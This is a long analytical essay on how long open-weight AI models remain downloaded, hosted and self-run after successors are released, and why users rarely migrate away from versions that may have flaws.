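The figure of about six weeks, which seemed to support the optimistic account of migration, comes from *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (Choksi, Mandel and Benthall, 2025). In the paper, engagement means activity on the Community tab that every model has on Hugging Face, where people can start discussions, comment or propose changes to the files. This is much narrower than use, but a reader could easily confuse the two when Hugging Face cites the figure as the mean duration of engagement with open models.

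The data cover 1,122,334 models from May 2022 to December 2024, of which only 94,997, or 8.5 per cent, had any discussion activity. That activity lasted 43.49 days on average and involved about two participants per model, so it was often a brief exchange between two people. The average duration includes bots and stray late comments, which lengthen it without adding any real discussion. For a separate analysis of changes over time, Choksi and colleagues kept only models with at least 100 days of activity. Comments on these models dropped sharply over roughly the first 50 days and then settled at a low level.

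The topics of the comments help explain why the discussion is so short. The paper examines models for MLX, Apple's software for running AI on its own computers, and finds that many comments came from users who had hit technical problems while trying to run a model locally. On the page for Meta's Llama 3 8B, a thread about rejected requests for access drew 53 responses. People have a reason to write when they cannot get a model or make it work, but much less reason once it works, even if they use it every day. A Community tab would likely be quiet if the model had been abandoned, and equally if thousands of people were using it without trouble.

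Downloads regularly continue long after discussion of a model has ended. According to AI World, Llama 3.1 and 3.2 were downloaded more than 500 million times in 2025, though even the newer family was already three months old when the year began. The exact number is doubtful because it is higher than Lambert and Brand's total for all Llama models up to March 2026. But even a fraction of it would be far more than expected from a model whose use lasted six weeks. Automated downloads widen the gap between downloads and discussion because they raise the download count without adding comments.

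Choksi and colleagues describe the decline as model obsolescence, and part of their evidence supports the idea that people move on to newer models. In the MLX group, discussion moved from one new release to the next, with very little continuing activity around any single model. Discussion also declined most steeply around the models with the largest communities, typically those with more than 100 contributors. This is good evidence that the people who comment turn their attention to newer models, but comments can't show whether they also delete the old ones or stop running them.

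The six-week figure is more directly relevant to warnings. If a developer finds a flaw six months after release and posts a notice on the Community tab, few people are likely to see the notice, no matter how many copies are in use.

### A growth curve for derivatives

New derivatives are another sign of a model's use, since someone who fine-tunes a model has gone further than downloading or discussing it. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, tried to predict their number with a formula that Wang, Song and Barabási had devised in 2013 for citations to scientific papers. The cumulative number of fine-tunes t months after a model's release is

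c(t) = m[exp(λΦ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1]

The formula takes the logarithm of the model's age, so going from month 1 to month 2 counts as much as going from month 12 to month 24. It subtracts μ, which sets how early the growth comes, and divides by σ, which sets how spread out the growth is. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The formula then multiplies this number by λ, the model's overall attractiveness, and takes the exponential, which makes the growth accelerate at first. The scale factor m is 1 throughout the study.

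Suppose a model has λ = 5, μ = 2 and σ = 1. These values are invented, and they give the following totals:

| Months since release | Φ | Total derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| 7.4 | 0.50 | 11 |
| 12 | 0.69 | 30 |
| 24 | 0.88 | 81 |
| 60 | 0.98 | 135 |
| No limit | 1 | 147 |

New derivatives would arrive fastest at about 14 months, at just under five a month, and the rate would stay above half that peak from about month 5 to month 31. By Trišović's definitions, this imaginary model has a time to peak of 14 months and a lifespan of a little over two years.

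The total levels off because Φ can never exceed 1, whatever the data. With m = 1, the final number is always exp(λ) − 1, and the monthly number of new derivatives always shrinks towards zero. Fitting the curve therefore cannot test whether people will keep building on an old model indefinitely, because the formula rules that out. A good fit to the first year or two would not answer the question either, because a model that never stopped gaining a small number of new derivatives could look much the same over that period.

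Lambert and Brand's data suggest that such a stream may exist. Meta's share of new derivatives fell from a peak of 44 per cent in August 2024, but it held at around 10 per cent from May 2025 to March 2026, even though Meta released few models in that time. Unless the total number of new derivatives was shrinking, people were still building on older Llama models at a fairly steady rate.

The fits are also less successful than the paper's summary suggests. Bhandari and colleagues list parameters for the 50 models with the most fine-tunes and mark ten of the fits as failures, including those for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They attribute the failures to irregular growth. But all ten fits have identical parameters, so the fitting program may never have moved from its starting values. All ten models also came out between July and September 2024, which left little history to fit.

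For another ten models, λ is above 30,000, and the implied final total has thousands of digits. Some ordinary-looking values also give implausible totals. Llama-2-7b's λ of 17.2 implies about 30 million eventual fine-tunes, many times the number of public models on the whole hub in 2025. The curve may describe growth over the months observed, but its predicted final totals for models like these are not credible.

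Bhandari and colleagues applied the same formula to downloads of DeepSeek-R1 and, from 20 days of data, expected the model to reach 1.3 billion within 75 days of its release. Lambert and Brand counted 24.8 million by 23 May 2026, sixteen months after the release, which is less than a fiftieth of the forecast. The forecast also exceeded the 942 million downloads that Lambert and Brand recorded for Alibaba's entire Qwen family by March 2026.

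Different ways of counting are unlikely to explain a gap that large. A more likely cause is that early data contain very little information about where growth will stop. Many combinations of λ, μ and σ produce nearly the same curve over the first 20 days, and because λ is in an exponent, small differences in λ produce large differences in the final total. In the invented example, raising λ from 5 to 6 increases the final total from 147 to 402. For the same reason, it is hard to estimate from a model's first weeks how long a flaw in it will matter.

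### How rankings can change while the leaders stay

Older research on the hub's rankings also seems to show rapid turnover. *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (Jones, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) compared the 1,000 most downloaded models on four dates between June 2022 and April 2024. About half the list changed from each date to the next. Across the four dates, 2,535 different models appeared on the list, compared with 1,127 packages on the equivalent list for NPM, the main registry of JavaScript software. An average of roughly 510 models and about 40 JavaScript packages entered their lists for the first time at each later date.

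Jones and colleagues take this as a sign that models stay in use for less time than ordinary software. Their data may overstate the difference. The first three lists came from three separate research collections, the earliest with about 10,400 models and the third with more than 281,000, so a model could seem to enter or leave the list because one collection had missed it. Some models also returned to the list after dropping out, which suggests that their users had not abandoned them. The results are also dated. The first list predates ChatGPT, and the others come from years when developers were adding many new kinds of model to the hub.

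The most downloaded models look far more stable today, and none of the top 25 in 2026 was released that year. Both findings can be true because a few models receive most of the downloads. According to The AI Wire, 1.5 per cent of the hub's repositories receive 99.2 per cent of its downloads. Bhandari and colleagues found downloads even more concentrated in their earlier data, where 249 of 714,018 models accounted for 80 per cent.

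The same percentage fall in downloads can remove a low-ranked model from a list of the most downloaded models but leave a high-ranked one on it. Suppose the list has 1,000 models and downloads are inversely proportional to rank, so that the second model has half as many as the first. The model ranked 25th then has 40 times as many downloads as the last, and would have to lose more than 97 per cent of them to drop off the list if the other models' downloads stayed the same. The model ranked 600th has only 1.7 times as many as the last, so halving its downloads would remove it. The same is true of any model ranked below 500th, which is half the list.

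Under the same rule, the top 25 models receive about half of the top 1,000's downloads, while the bottom 500 together receive only about 9 per cent. All 500 could be replaced between one list and the next with little effect on what most people are running. Counting how many models have changed gives the 900th model the same weight as the first, so the share of downloads that has moved is a better measure for judging the harm from a flaw.

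A model can also drop off the list without losing users. If every other model's downloads doubled, a model in 600th place whose downloads held steady would fall to about 1,200th. The hub was growing quickly throughout the period Jones and colleagues studied, so some models that dropped out of the top 1,000 may have had as many users on the last date as on the first.

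## Which versions run on hosted services and on private servers

Traffic records and server scans come closer to measuring use than download counts do, because they show which models are running or installed. On hosted services, the most popular models change within months, although some versions keep a large share of requests after newer ones are released. On private servers, older model families still ranked highest in 2025, and many owners seem to have added new models without removing the old ones.

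### Llama's fall on OpenRouter

OpenRouter sends software developers' requests to the hosted model they choose. It measures traffic in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes, so unused copies of a model don't add to the total.

In the monthly series that OpenRouter gave Lambert and Brand, Meta's share of open-model tokens fell from 37.4 per cent in January 2025 to zero by August. People may still have been using Llama then, because OpenRouter supplied figures for only the ten most used open models each month, and a developer whose models all rank below tenth appears to have no traffic. If the tenth model had 2 per cent of the tokens, for example, five Meta models just below it could have had nearly 10 per cent between them, and the series would still show zero.

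Other counts from the same platform suggest that some Llama traffic continued. Using OpenRouter's public usage figures, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that Meta was among several smaller developers that each kept between 1 and 10 per cent of all tokens, including those from closed models, during 2025. In *State of AI*, a larger study by OpenRouter staff and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) counted 3.96 trillion tokens for Llama models between November 2024 and November 2025. That put Meta third among developers of open models, behind DeepSeek with 14.37 trillion and Qwen with 5.59 trillion. The count combines all thirteen months, so much of Meta's total may date from before the summer.

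A developer with more than a third of the traffic dropped out of the top ten entirely within seven months. Llama's downloads, by contrast, continued at tens of millions a month.

New models can gain a large share just as quickly. Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, and by January it had 27.2 per cent of the tokens in Lambert and Brand's series. They note that the model had no corresponding presence in Hugging Face downloads, which can happen when hosts serve customers from their own copies. Xiaomi had no share before then, so MiMo's users either had left other developers' models or were new to OpenRouter.

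DeepSeek's figures are harder to interpret because the series groups models by developer. Its V3 and R1 models reached 75.6 per cent of the tokens in June 2025, and Lambert and Brand write that they still had 31.1 per cent in January 2026, but the January figure probably includes newer versions such as V3.2. It shows that many customers stayed with DeepSeek, but not how many kept using the same model.

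### What a new release does to older models

Demirer and colleagues found rapid turnover among all the models on OpenRouter, including closed ones. The ten most used models in December 2025 accounted for about 60 per cent of tokens, up from about 30 per cent in September and none in February, when their developers had not yet released them. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was one of the leading models early in the year but had a negligible share by the end.

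They also found that new versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet took most of their traffic from earlier versions of Sonnet and had little effect on other companies' models. By contrast, use of Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 grew quickly without an immediate drop in the use of other models. A popular new release may therefore bring in new work without reducing the old versions' traffic.

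For migration to correct a model's flaws, users need to move to the same developer's successor, as Sonnet users did. But all three examples are closed models. Anthropic's customers were also choosing between two versions from one supplier at nearly the same price, while a Llama customer who wanted something better in mid-2025 had good reason to look at DeepSeek or Qwen.

Some OpenRouter users stay with older models, even though switching can be as simple as changing a name in the request. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, an account of a workshop where Fradkin presented these results, reports that the organizers were surprised that older models often keep users after newer ones come out.

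How fast users switch to newer models also depends on what they use the model for. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers adopted new models quickly. The leading programming model changed from Claude 3.5 to 3.7, then to 4 and 4.5, right after each release. Users in the legal category also switched quickly, but those in trivia and marketing had not yet moved to the latest version of the model they used most.

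Aubakirova and colleagues classified about 52 per cent of open-model tokens as roleplay, which includes interactive stories and conversations with fictional characters, and only 15 to 20 per cent as programming. According to Demirer and colleagues, roleplay users mostly choose models well below the top of the capability rankings. If these users care less about capability than programmers do, they have less reason to move to a more capable successor and may keep a flawed version longer.

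Many people use hosted models through applications whose developers choose the model. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that only 35.8 per cent of applications in April 2026 data from OpenRouter used two or more models in a month. Demirer and colleagues found that most firms that used several models still sent more than 90 per cent of their usage to one.

When an application changes models, all its users are likely to move at once, including those who have never heard of the flaw, but they all stay on the old version if the developer does nothing. A warning about a flawed version would therefore have to reach only the developers, who are far fewer than the users. But if the application with the most vulnerable users never changes models, those users remain exposed to the flaw even when other applications switch.

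Most switching to a new model seems to happen early. In a preliminary analysis that the later paper replaced, Fradkin (2025) found that adoption of new models on OpenRouter rises rapidly and then stabilizes within weeks. A developer who has not switched by then may need another reason to, such as a price rise or a shutdown notice.

### How long users stay with a hosted model

Aubakirova and colleagues grouped each model's users by the month they started using it. They then calculated the share of each group, or cohort, that used the model in each later month. Someone who skips a month counts as retained again on returning, so the share can rise as well as fall.

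Most cohorts shrank quickly. Tunguz (2025), an investor who analysed the study's charts, estimated that most models lose 60 to 70 per cent of their users within the first month. He estimated that DeepSeek R1 kept 25 to 35 per cent of its users after one month, and Claude 4 Sonnet 40 to 50 per cent. The cohorts that lasted best were people who began using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June. About 40 per cent of them were still active five months later. Both models are closed. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, an open model, kept few users from any cohort.

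These losses overstate how fast the use of a model falls, because the study counts someone who tried it once the same as a company that runs its product on it. Suppose 1,000 people start using a model. If 700 send ten requests each and never return, while the other 300 send 1,000 requests each a month, the model loses 70 per cent of its users after the first month but only about 2 per cent of its traffic.

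Aubakirova and colleagues explain the durable cohorts by comparing them to Cinderella and her slipper. In their account, users try each new model on a task that earlier ones could not do, and those who find a model that fits build their systems around it and stay. This is plausible, but the researchers could not test it directly because they had only records such as times and token counts and did not see what individual users asked the models to do. Later cohorts might also have lasted less well simply because they had more alternatives.

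Unusually, some users of DeepSeek's models left and then came back. Retention among people who started using R1 in April 2025 rose again around the third month, and one cohort of V3-0324 users showed a similar rise around the second. Aubakirova and colleagues think these users had tried other models and concluded that DeepSeek's suited them better. Leaving a flawed open model therefore doesn't always end a user's exposure to its flaws, because the user can return to it for as long as any host still offers it, or run it privately after that.

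The cohort data are also limited evidence about migration because they measure time from a user's first month with a model, while the relevant period for a flaw begins when the successor is released. The charts don't distinguish a user who leaves after six weeks for a cheaper rival, when no successor is available, from one who moves to the corrected version.

### Older versions on Chinese hosted services

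The best evidence that people still use older open models on hosted services after newer versions come out is from AI Ping, a Chinese service that directs requests to different hosts and measures the hosts' performance. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, analysed a sample of its requests from the last quarter of 2025. DeepSeek-V3 and R1, counted together, received 32 per cent of the requests among the 16 groups of models shown, and the newer DeepSeek-V3.2 came second with about 25 per cent.

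The older models led V3.2 partly because customers had little time to move before the quarter ended. DeepSeek released an experimental V3.2 at the end of September and the final version only on 1 December. The combined group may also include customers who moved to a newer version within it, for example from the original R1 to the May 2025 update. Even so, R1 and V3 were about a year old by then, and DeepSeek had released V3.1 in between.

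Two older models from Alibaba also remained in use. Qwen2.5-72B still had a high request volume, although Alibaba had replaced the Qwen2.5 generation with Qwen3 in April 2025. Its users had no obvious successor at first, because the initial Qwen3 range had nothing between 32 billion and 235 billion parameters. QwQ-32B, a model for step-by-step reasoning, kept some traffic after Alibaba released Qwen3-32B, which is the same size, but Li and colleagues describe that traffic as limited.

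Li and colleagues warn against using these results to judge how quickly customers replace a version, because the figures show only how requests were divided among versions during one period. A version with 32 per cent of requests might have had 80 per cent three months earlier, or it might have had 32 per cent all year. The researchers say that measuring the speed of replacement would require tracking a version's use from the date of a new release, or following individual groups of customers as they move. They think customers probably keep a version because they have already tested it in their applications, but they offer this only as a possible explanation.

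The sample is also specialized. About 89 per cent of requests came from within China, and it excludes customers who deal directly with a host. Several of the researchers work for AI Ping, which benefits if readers believe that choosing the right host matters. That is a reason for caution about the paper's claims of savings from switching hosts, but it matters much less for the findings on which versions customers used.

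Customers who request a particular version may not get the model its developer published. Li and colleagues note that hosts can quantize a model, fine-tune it, add safety filters or send some requests to a related version, all under the original name. A filter could reduce the harm from a flaw even if every customer stayed on the old version, and quantizing or fine-tuning could make the flaw worse. The number of requests for a flawed version is therefore an imperfect measure of how often customers encounter the flaw.

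### How a hosted service retires a version

A host usually retires a model much as a closed developer does, with a notice and an end date. After that date, the host can reject requests for the old model or answer them with the new one. If it rejects them, the customer's software stops working until someone chooses another model. If it redirects them, even customers who ignored the notice move to the new model, but this can cause problems for an application that depended on the old model's behaviour. A host can avoid this procedure by selling a model under a name without a version number and changing the model behind that name.

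Hosts have a commercial reason to retire unpopular versions, since every model they keep ready to answer requests takes up expensive hardware. Yet Demirer and colleagues say that withdrawals on OpenRouter are less common than one might expect. Qwen2-7B was still sold there in late 2025 for about five cents per million tokens, more than a year after Alibaba released Qwen2.5. According to the figures in Aubakirova and colleagues' study, customers used DeepSeek-V3-0324 roughly 4,400 times as much. A superseded version can therefore remain available long after its hosted use has almost ended.

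A host's decision to retire a model matters most when no other host offers it. In the month to 6 December 2025, Demirer and colleagues counted 137 open models on OpenRouter that had a single host, 32 that had two, and 14 that had ten or more. If a model's only host drops it, OpenRouter's customers have to switch to another model or run it themselves. Popular models have more hosts. Of the 29 hosts that AI Ping listed, 23 offered DeepSeek-V3 or R1, the same number that offered the newer V3.1, so a customer whose host retired R1 would have had plenty of others to choose from.

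The most popular open models are the hardest to retire from hosted services, and a flaw in them would affect the most people. Dozens of competing companies in several countries would have to remove such a model, and any that refused could pick up the others' customers. If the companies did agree, they could reach nearly everyone using the model on their services, because each host knows which accounts use which models.

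### What server scans find

Nobody has a comparable customer list for self-hosted models. The closest substitute is a scan of the internet for servers that respond to outside requests and list the models they have. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, ran such a scan with Censys, a company that maps devices on the internet, and published the results in January 2026 as *Silent Brothers*. Over 293 days, they recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 servers with Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models on one's own hardware. The Hacker News (2026) reported that just over 30 per cent of the servers were in China.

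Llama was the most common model family on these servers, followed by Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2. SentinelLABS describes this ranking as completely stable, meaning that it was the same whether counted by observations, by servers or by the days on which each server appeared. The comparison was not between dates, so it does not show whether operators moved to newer versions.

The family names can also cover more than one version. Ollama labels a model by its architecture, so Qwen2.5 has the same label as Qwen2, and the Llama label covers several generations as well as other developers' models with the same design. Qwen3 and Gemma 3 have their own labels. If SentinelLABS used Ollama's labels, as its names suggest, then older Qwen and Gemma generations ranked above Qwen3 and Gemma 3, which were both available by the end of April 2025. However, the ranking covers the whole period of the scan, so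 the newer models had less time to be observed.

The average number of models on a server rose from three in March to four in the last months of the year. This suggests that owners were adding new models faster than they deleted old ones, although the increase could also have come from new servers with larger collections. Nearly a quarter of all the servers had both a Llama and a Qwen2 model.

Keeping an old model takes little disk space. Most of the models in the scan were quantized to four bits per weight, and at that precision a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 4 gigabytes. SentinelLABS found that servers on home and telecom networks had more models than average but were less often running one when scanned. Another group of about 5,000 servers was available 87 per cent of the time and had an average of 1.8 models running. A list of installed models therefore doesn't show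 whether a model is in constant use or its owner has forgotten about it.

The scan covers an unusual group of self-hosters. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the machine it is on, so the scan misses most people who run a model on a laptop and organizations that keep their servers on an internal network. Owners of publicly reachable servers may be less careful than others and slower to update their models, or they may be enthusiasts who try every new release. It is unclear which kind is more common, so the direction of the bias is unknown. The scan also leaves out servers that use other software, which large companies often prefer.

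SentinelLABS saw 36 per cent of the servers just once, while the 13 per cent it saw more than 100 times produced about three quarters of the observations. Some of the short-lived servers may be the same machine counted repeatedly, because a home internet connection's address can change. The more persistent group, about 23,000 servers, is more useful for studying how long people keep old versions.

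### How fast the two groups move

In August 2025, no Llama model was among the ten most used open models on OpenRouter, but Llama was the most common family on the servers that SentinelLABS scanned from March to December. Taken at face value, these findings indicate that customers of hosted services had left Llama while people running models on their own servers still used it.

Model size explains part of that contrast. People who run a model at home usually need a small one, while OpenRouter's customers can use models far too large for their own hardware. Aubakirova and colleagues found that models with fewer than 15 billion parameters were losing share on OpenRouter, but they warn that total use of small models may still have grown, because so much of it happens on private machines. Some of the Llama models on those machines may never have had many hosted users.

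OpenRouter's token counts measure use, while the scan mostly records which models people have installed. A server owner who switched every task to Qwen3 but left Llama on the disk would still count as a Llama owner in the scan. The same switch on OpenRouter would show up in the next month's traffic.

Self-hosters probably still move more slowly. A hosted customer can switch models without downloading anything, and may have to switch when the provider retires a model, which a self-hoster never has to do. The difference is probably smaller for typical hosted customers than for OpenRouter's, who are disproportionately young companies and app developers, according to Demirer and colleagues. A hosted service can also have many customers on old versions, as in the AI Ping sample, where year-old DeepSeek models still received almost a third of requests.

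Turnover on hosted services can be measured at least roughly. Meta's share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter almost certainly fell to less than half its January 2025 peak by August, in under seven months. No equivalent figure exists for self-hosting. Researchers could produce one from SentinelLABS's 23,000 persistent servers by taking those that had a given version in March and checking how many still had it, and still ran it, in December.

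## Why users stay with an old version or move to a new one

Users have reason to move to a newer version when its benefits outweigh the work and risk of replacing the old one. That work may take a hobbyist an evening, but for a company with a tested system it can cost more than the improvement will ever bring in. Often nobody makes this comparison, because the old model's name is written into a program that still works. Replacement seems to be rare. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) found 1,426 changes to the models used in 310 software projects. Only 44 of these changes replaced one model with another.

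### The switching inequality

A user who weighs costs and benefits moves to a newer version when

g · T > C

where g is the expected gain per month, T is the number of months of use that remain, and C is the switching cost.

Suppose an insurance company uses an open-weight model to read claim forms, in a system that its auditors have approved. A newer version makes fewer mistakes and would save $2,000 a month in staff time (all amounts here are invented), or $48,000 over the 24 months the company expects to keep the system. Switching would cost $60,000: $35,000 to repeat the auditors' tests, $10,000 to rewrite the prompts, and $15,000 to run both versions side by side for a while. This is more than the company would save, so it keeps the old version.

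A hobbyist who chats with a model at home might value the same improvement at $10 a month for six months, or $60 in total. Installing and trying the successor takes an evening, which the hobbyist values at $20. The hobbyist therefore moves to the successor, unless running it requires a new $500 graphics card.

Frequent releases can make the company slower to move. If it expected to switch again in six months, the first switch would save only $12,000. If the version released after those six months saves $4,000 a month compared with the original, it would save $72,000 over the remaining 18 months of use, so the company would wait for it and skip the one in between.

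The company also can't know g until it has tested the successor on its own forms. It has to pay for that test even if it decides to keep the old model, which gives it a reason not to run the test.

The main weakness of relying on this calculation to correct flaws is that g includes only what the user cares about. If the insurer's model would also help a stranger write malware, a successor that refuses doesn't benefit the insurer. For people who prefer the flaw, removing it makes g smaller.

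### How often software projects replace a model

Banyongrakkul and colleagues compared the models named in consecutive releases of the same project, across 2,814 pairs of releases. The models changed in only 14.4 per cent of the pairs, while the project's ordinary software libraries changed in 38.1 per cent. Of the 1,426 model changes, 1,263 were additions, 119 were removals and 44 were replacements.

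The figure of 44 replacements is a low estimate because a change counted only if a single edit removed the old model and added the new one in the same file, and if the code or the developer's message made the intention clear. Even if every removal were part of an unrecognized replacement, there would be 163 replacements, far fewer than the additions.

The study included only projects with regular and recent releases, and unmaintained projects probably replace models even less often. Many of the models were small components, though, and the one developers added most often was bert-base-uncased, a text-analysis model from 2018. The study also didn't check whether a successor existed each time a project kept its model, so some projects may have had nothing to move to.

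### What a switch costs

Testing is probably the largest burden for organizations changing versions, though the evidence is indirect. Li and colleagues could only suggest it as a reason hosted customers keep old versions. Banyongrakkul and colleagues found a stated reason for 328 of the model changes, and for 107 of those the reason was a gap in testing. Typically a developer added a model to check that existing code worked. One project added multilingual models to test its handling of nine African languages. If projects are still building such tests, many presumably can't tell quickly whether a newer version would work.

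Moving to a new version can also mean rewriting prompts, because users adjust their instructions to suit one version. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) tested five ways of writing a prompt on three pairs of older and newer models, using 218 Python programming tasks. On OpenAI's newer model, elaborate prompts helped less than on the older one and sometimes made results worse. On Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, adding worked examples to prompts still helped considerably, as it had on its predecessor, Qwen2 7B.

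The Qwen pair is the closest to an ordinary open-weight upgrade because both models are the same size, whereas the newer Mistral model in the study had 123 billion parameters and the older one 7 billion. The Qwen results suggest that some prompting habits carry over. But Rudyk and colleagues tested general techniques, so a company that has spent months adjusting the wording of one prompt could still find that the newer model responds to it differently.

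The successor may also fail on cases that the old version handled. Researchers call such a case a negative flip, and the negative flip rate is

NFR = (cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong) / (all cases)

*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers at Apple and the University of California, San Diego, measured this rate for several open-weight models. For each task, the researchers trained one adapter on the old base model and another on the new one, using the same method and data. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation of a situation, PIQA tests everyday physical common sense, and GSM8K consists of school maths problems. The table's last column is the negative flip rate divided by the old version's accuracy.

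| Update | Task | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Negative flips | Old successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | HellaSwag | 72.7% | 72.9% | 10.3% | 14% |
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | PIQA | 74.9% | 74.8% | 11.6% | 15% |
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | GSM8K | 24.5% | 33.1% | 8.5% | 35% |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 | HellaSwag | 69.8% | 78.0% | 3.1% | 4% |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 | GSM8K | 30.0% | 48.2% | 5.9% | 20% |

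The two Llama versions have almost the same accuracy on HellaSwag, but the newer one fails on 14 per cent of the questions that the older one got right. Those failures are 10.3 per cent of all the questions, and they are offset by another 10.4 per cent that only the newer version got right. In maths the newer version is clearly better overall, but it fails on about a third of the problems that the older one could solve. If the insurer's staff have learned which forms the old model misreads, an equally accurate successor that misreads other forms is worse for them until they learn which ones.

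Some of these flips reflect luck rather than lost ability. PIQA offers only two answers per question, so the old model guessed some correctly, and a successor can guess those wrong without being less capable. Luck can't explain much of the loss in maths, where the model has to produce the exact number.

Echterhoff and colleagues also reduced the problem by giving the new model's adapter further training. The training target was the old model's predictions wherever the adapter was wrong and the new model's own predictions elsewhere. This cut negative flips on HellaSwag by about 40 per cent for the Llama update and raised accuracy, but it cut them by only 11 per cent on the maths problems. They warn that the method may transfer the old model's biases to the new one, a risk they did not study. A new model that imitates the old one more closely is easier to adopt, but it may also be more likely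 to have the same flaws.

Switching is harder when a user has an adapter, which is tied to its base model, or when the successor does not fit the user's hardware. *Leveraging Language Models to Discover Evidence-Based Actions for OSS Sustainability* (2026), for example, describes a search for a model that could run on a local server with 12 gigabytes of graphics memory, so that the text it processed stayed private. The researchers shortlisted Llama3-8B, Mixtral-8x7B, MistralLite-7B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, all from 2024 or earlier. Hardware can't fully explain why the shortlist had only older models, because Qwen3-8B, which is the same size as Llama3-8B, had been available since April 2025.

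Licence changes can lead users to stay or move. Someone who dislikes a successor's terms can stay with the old version. In the one documented example here, though, a developer moved to gte-base-en-v1.5, a model for comparing texts, because the previous model required users to log in and accept an agreement. Access rules and usage policies explained only three of the 328 changes with a stated reason.

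Some experiments require an old model. Rudyk and colleagues considered only models whose training data predated February 2024, when the tasks their test is based on appeared, because a newer model might have been trained on the answers. *From Cosmetic to Structural* (2026), a study of AI agents that tidy up program code, used Qwen3-Coder-30B, by then more than a year old. The stated reasons were that the model fits on a single data-centre graphics card and that open weights keep the experiment reproducible.

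### What a newer version offers

The most obvious reason to move is to get better results at the same running cost. Echterhoff and colleagues used Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, 7 billion parameters, which should cost about the same to run. By moving, a user with maths problems would have got about 35 per cent more of them right, while someone whose work resembled HellaSwag would have gained almost nothing. A successor's appeal therefore depends heavily on the task, and its average score on public tests may be a poor guide to how much a particular user would gain.

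Customers who use a hosted model and mainly want lower bills can also switch hosts and keep the same model. Li and colleagues calculated that choosing among hosts would cut the cost of using Qwen3-32B by 37.8 per cent compared with buying it directly from its developer. A saving that large gives customers less reason to try a newer version, although the estimate comes from a company that sells a service for routing requests among hosts.

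Resource and performance pressures were the reason for 43 of the 328 changes. Some of these changes were to a smaller model of the same generation. For example, one project replaced the speech-recognition model whisper-small with whisper-tiny to save disk space. Such a move would not correct a flaw shared by the whole generation.

The most common reason for a change was to add new abilities, such as generating images, transcribing speech or predicting the structure of proteins. This accounted for 120 changes, most of which added a new model without removing an old one. Banyongrakkul and colleagues tracked separate lines of development within the projects and found that 85 ended with more models than they started with. The typical line among these doubled its number of models, and 35 never removed or replaced any. SentinelLABS found that the average number of models installed on private servers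 also rose during 2025.

Banyongrakkul and colleagues sorted the stated reasons for model changes into 20 categories, none of which concerns a safety or security flaw in a model. The closest is poor or inconsistent output, which explained four changes. Earlier research that they review does list security among the reasons developers replace or remove ordinary libraries. More than three quarters of the model changes came without explanation, so developers may have had safety reasons that they didn't write down. But 29 of the 44 replacements did have a stated reason, and if concern about flaws were widespread, it should have appeared among those reasons at least occasionally.

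### When nobody makes a choice

The inequality applies only if someone compares the versions. But a program usually loads a model with one line of code containing the model's name, and it keeps requesting that model until somebody edits the line. The same is true of test pipelines and of code that readers copy from tutorials, although it is unclear how much use comes from tutorials.

It can be hard to find every line that names a model. Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Software Dependencies 2.0*, examined 401 GitHub projects and found model names scattered across source code, settings files and instructions. Only 21.2 per cent of the projects documented their models anywhere outside the code. A team that learns of a flaw in one version may therefore need to search its own software to find out whether it uses that version.

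Software libraries are easier to keep current than models because a package manager, the program that installs them, can fetch the newest release under the same name. According to Hugging Face's *Models Frequently Asked Questions*, each model repository should by convention contain one trained model, and a version trained on different data should go into a new repository. A program set to load Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct will therefore never switch to Qwen3-8B automatically.

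A program that loads a model from a repository requests the latest revision by default, so the files it receives can change. A developer can prevent this by pinning the model to one exact revision, which never changes. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) reports that the files containing the model itself had changed in about a third of 52,227 language-model repositories, though some of those changes may only be makers uploading a model in stages.

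A model's original developer can correct a flaw in some copies without waiting for users to act, by replacing the weights under the old name. Unpinned programs would pick up the correction the next time they checked the hub. But owners who had tested the old weights would find their systems behaving differently without warning, which pinning prevents. The new weights would also not reach pinned programs, copies that other people had uploaded, or machines without an internet connection.

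### The pointer to a newer version

Hugging Face lets developers take the gentler step of linking an old model's page to its successor. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains that developers do this by naming the successor in the new_version field of the old model's card, the file that describes the model. If the successor's card names a still newer version, the old model's page links to the newest in the chain.

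On Hugging Face, a developer can link an older model to its successor by adding a field to the older model's card, but can't create the link from the successor's page. The field only changes what people see on the older model's page. It doesn't redirect downloads, so it has no effect on a program that requests the old model by name. Readers learn from it that a newer version exists, but not that the old one has a flaw.

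Some developers linked an old model to its newer version only after someone suggested it. In autumn 2024, davanstrien, a Hugging Face employee, proposed a link from Qwen2-72B to Qwen2.5-72B so that people would use the latest version (*Expose metadata link to next version of the model*). The Qwen team accepted, and Mistral accepted a similar proposal for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, but a third proposal was still waiting for approval in January 2025. Another employee, Aarsen, told a developer that some people preferred not to have the button linking to the newer version (*Optional*).

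The Mistral link doesn't seem to have made the successor more popular. v0.2 was still well ahead of v0.3 in Lambert and Brand's May 2026 snapshot, more than a year and a half later. v0.2's lead might have been larger without the link, and many of the requests probably came from programs.

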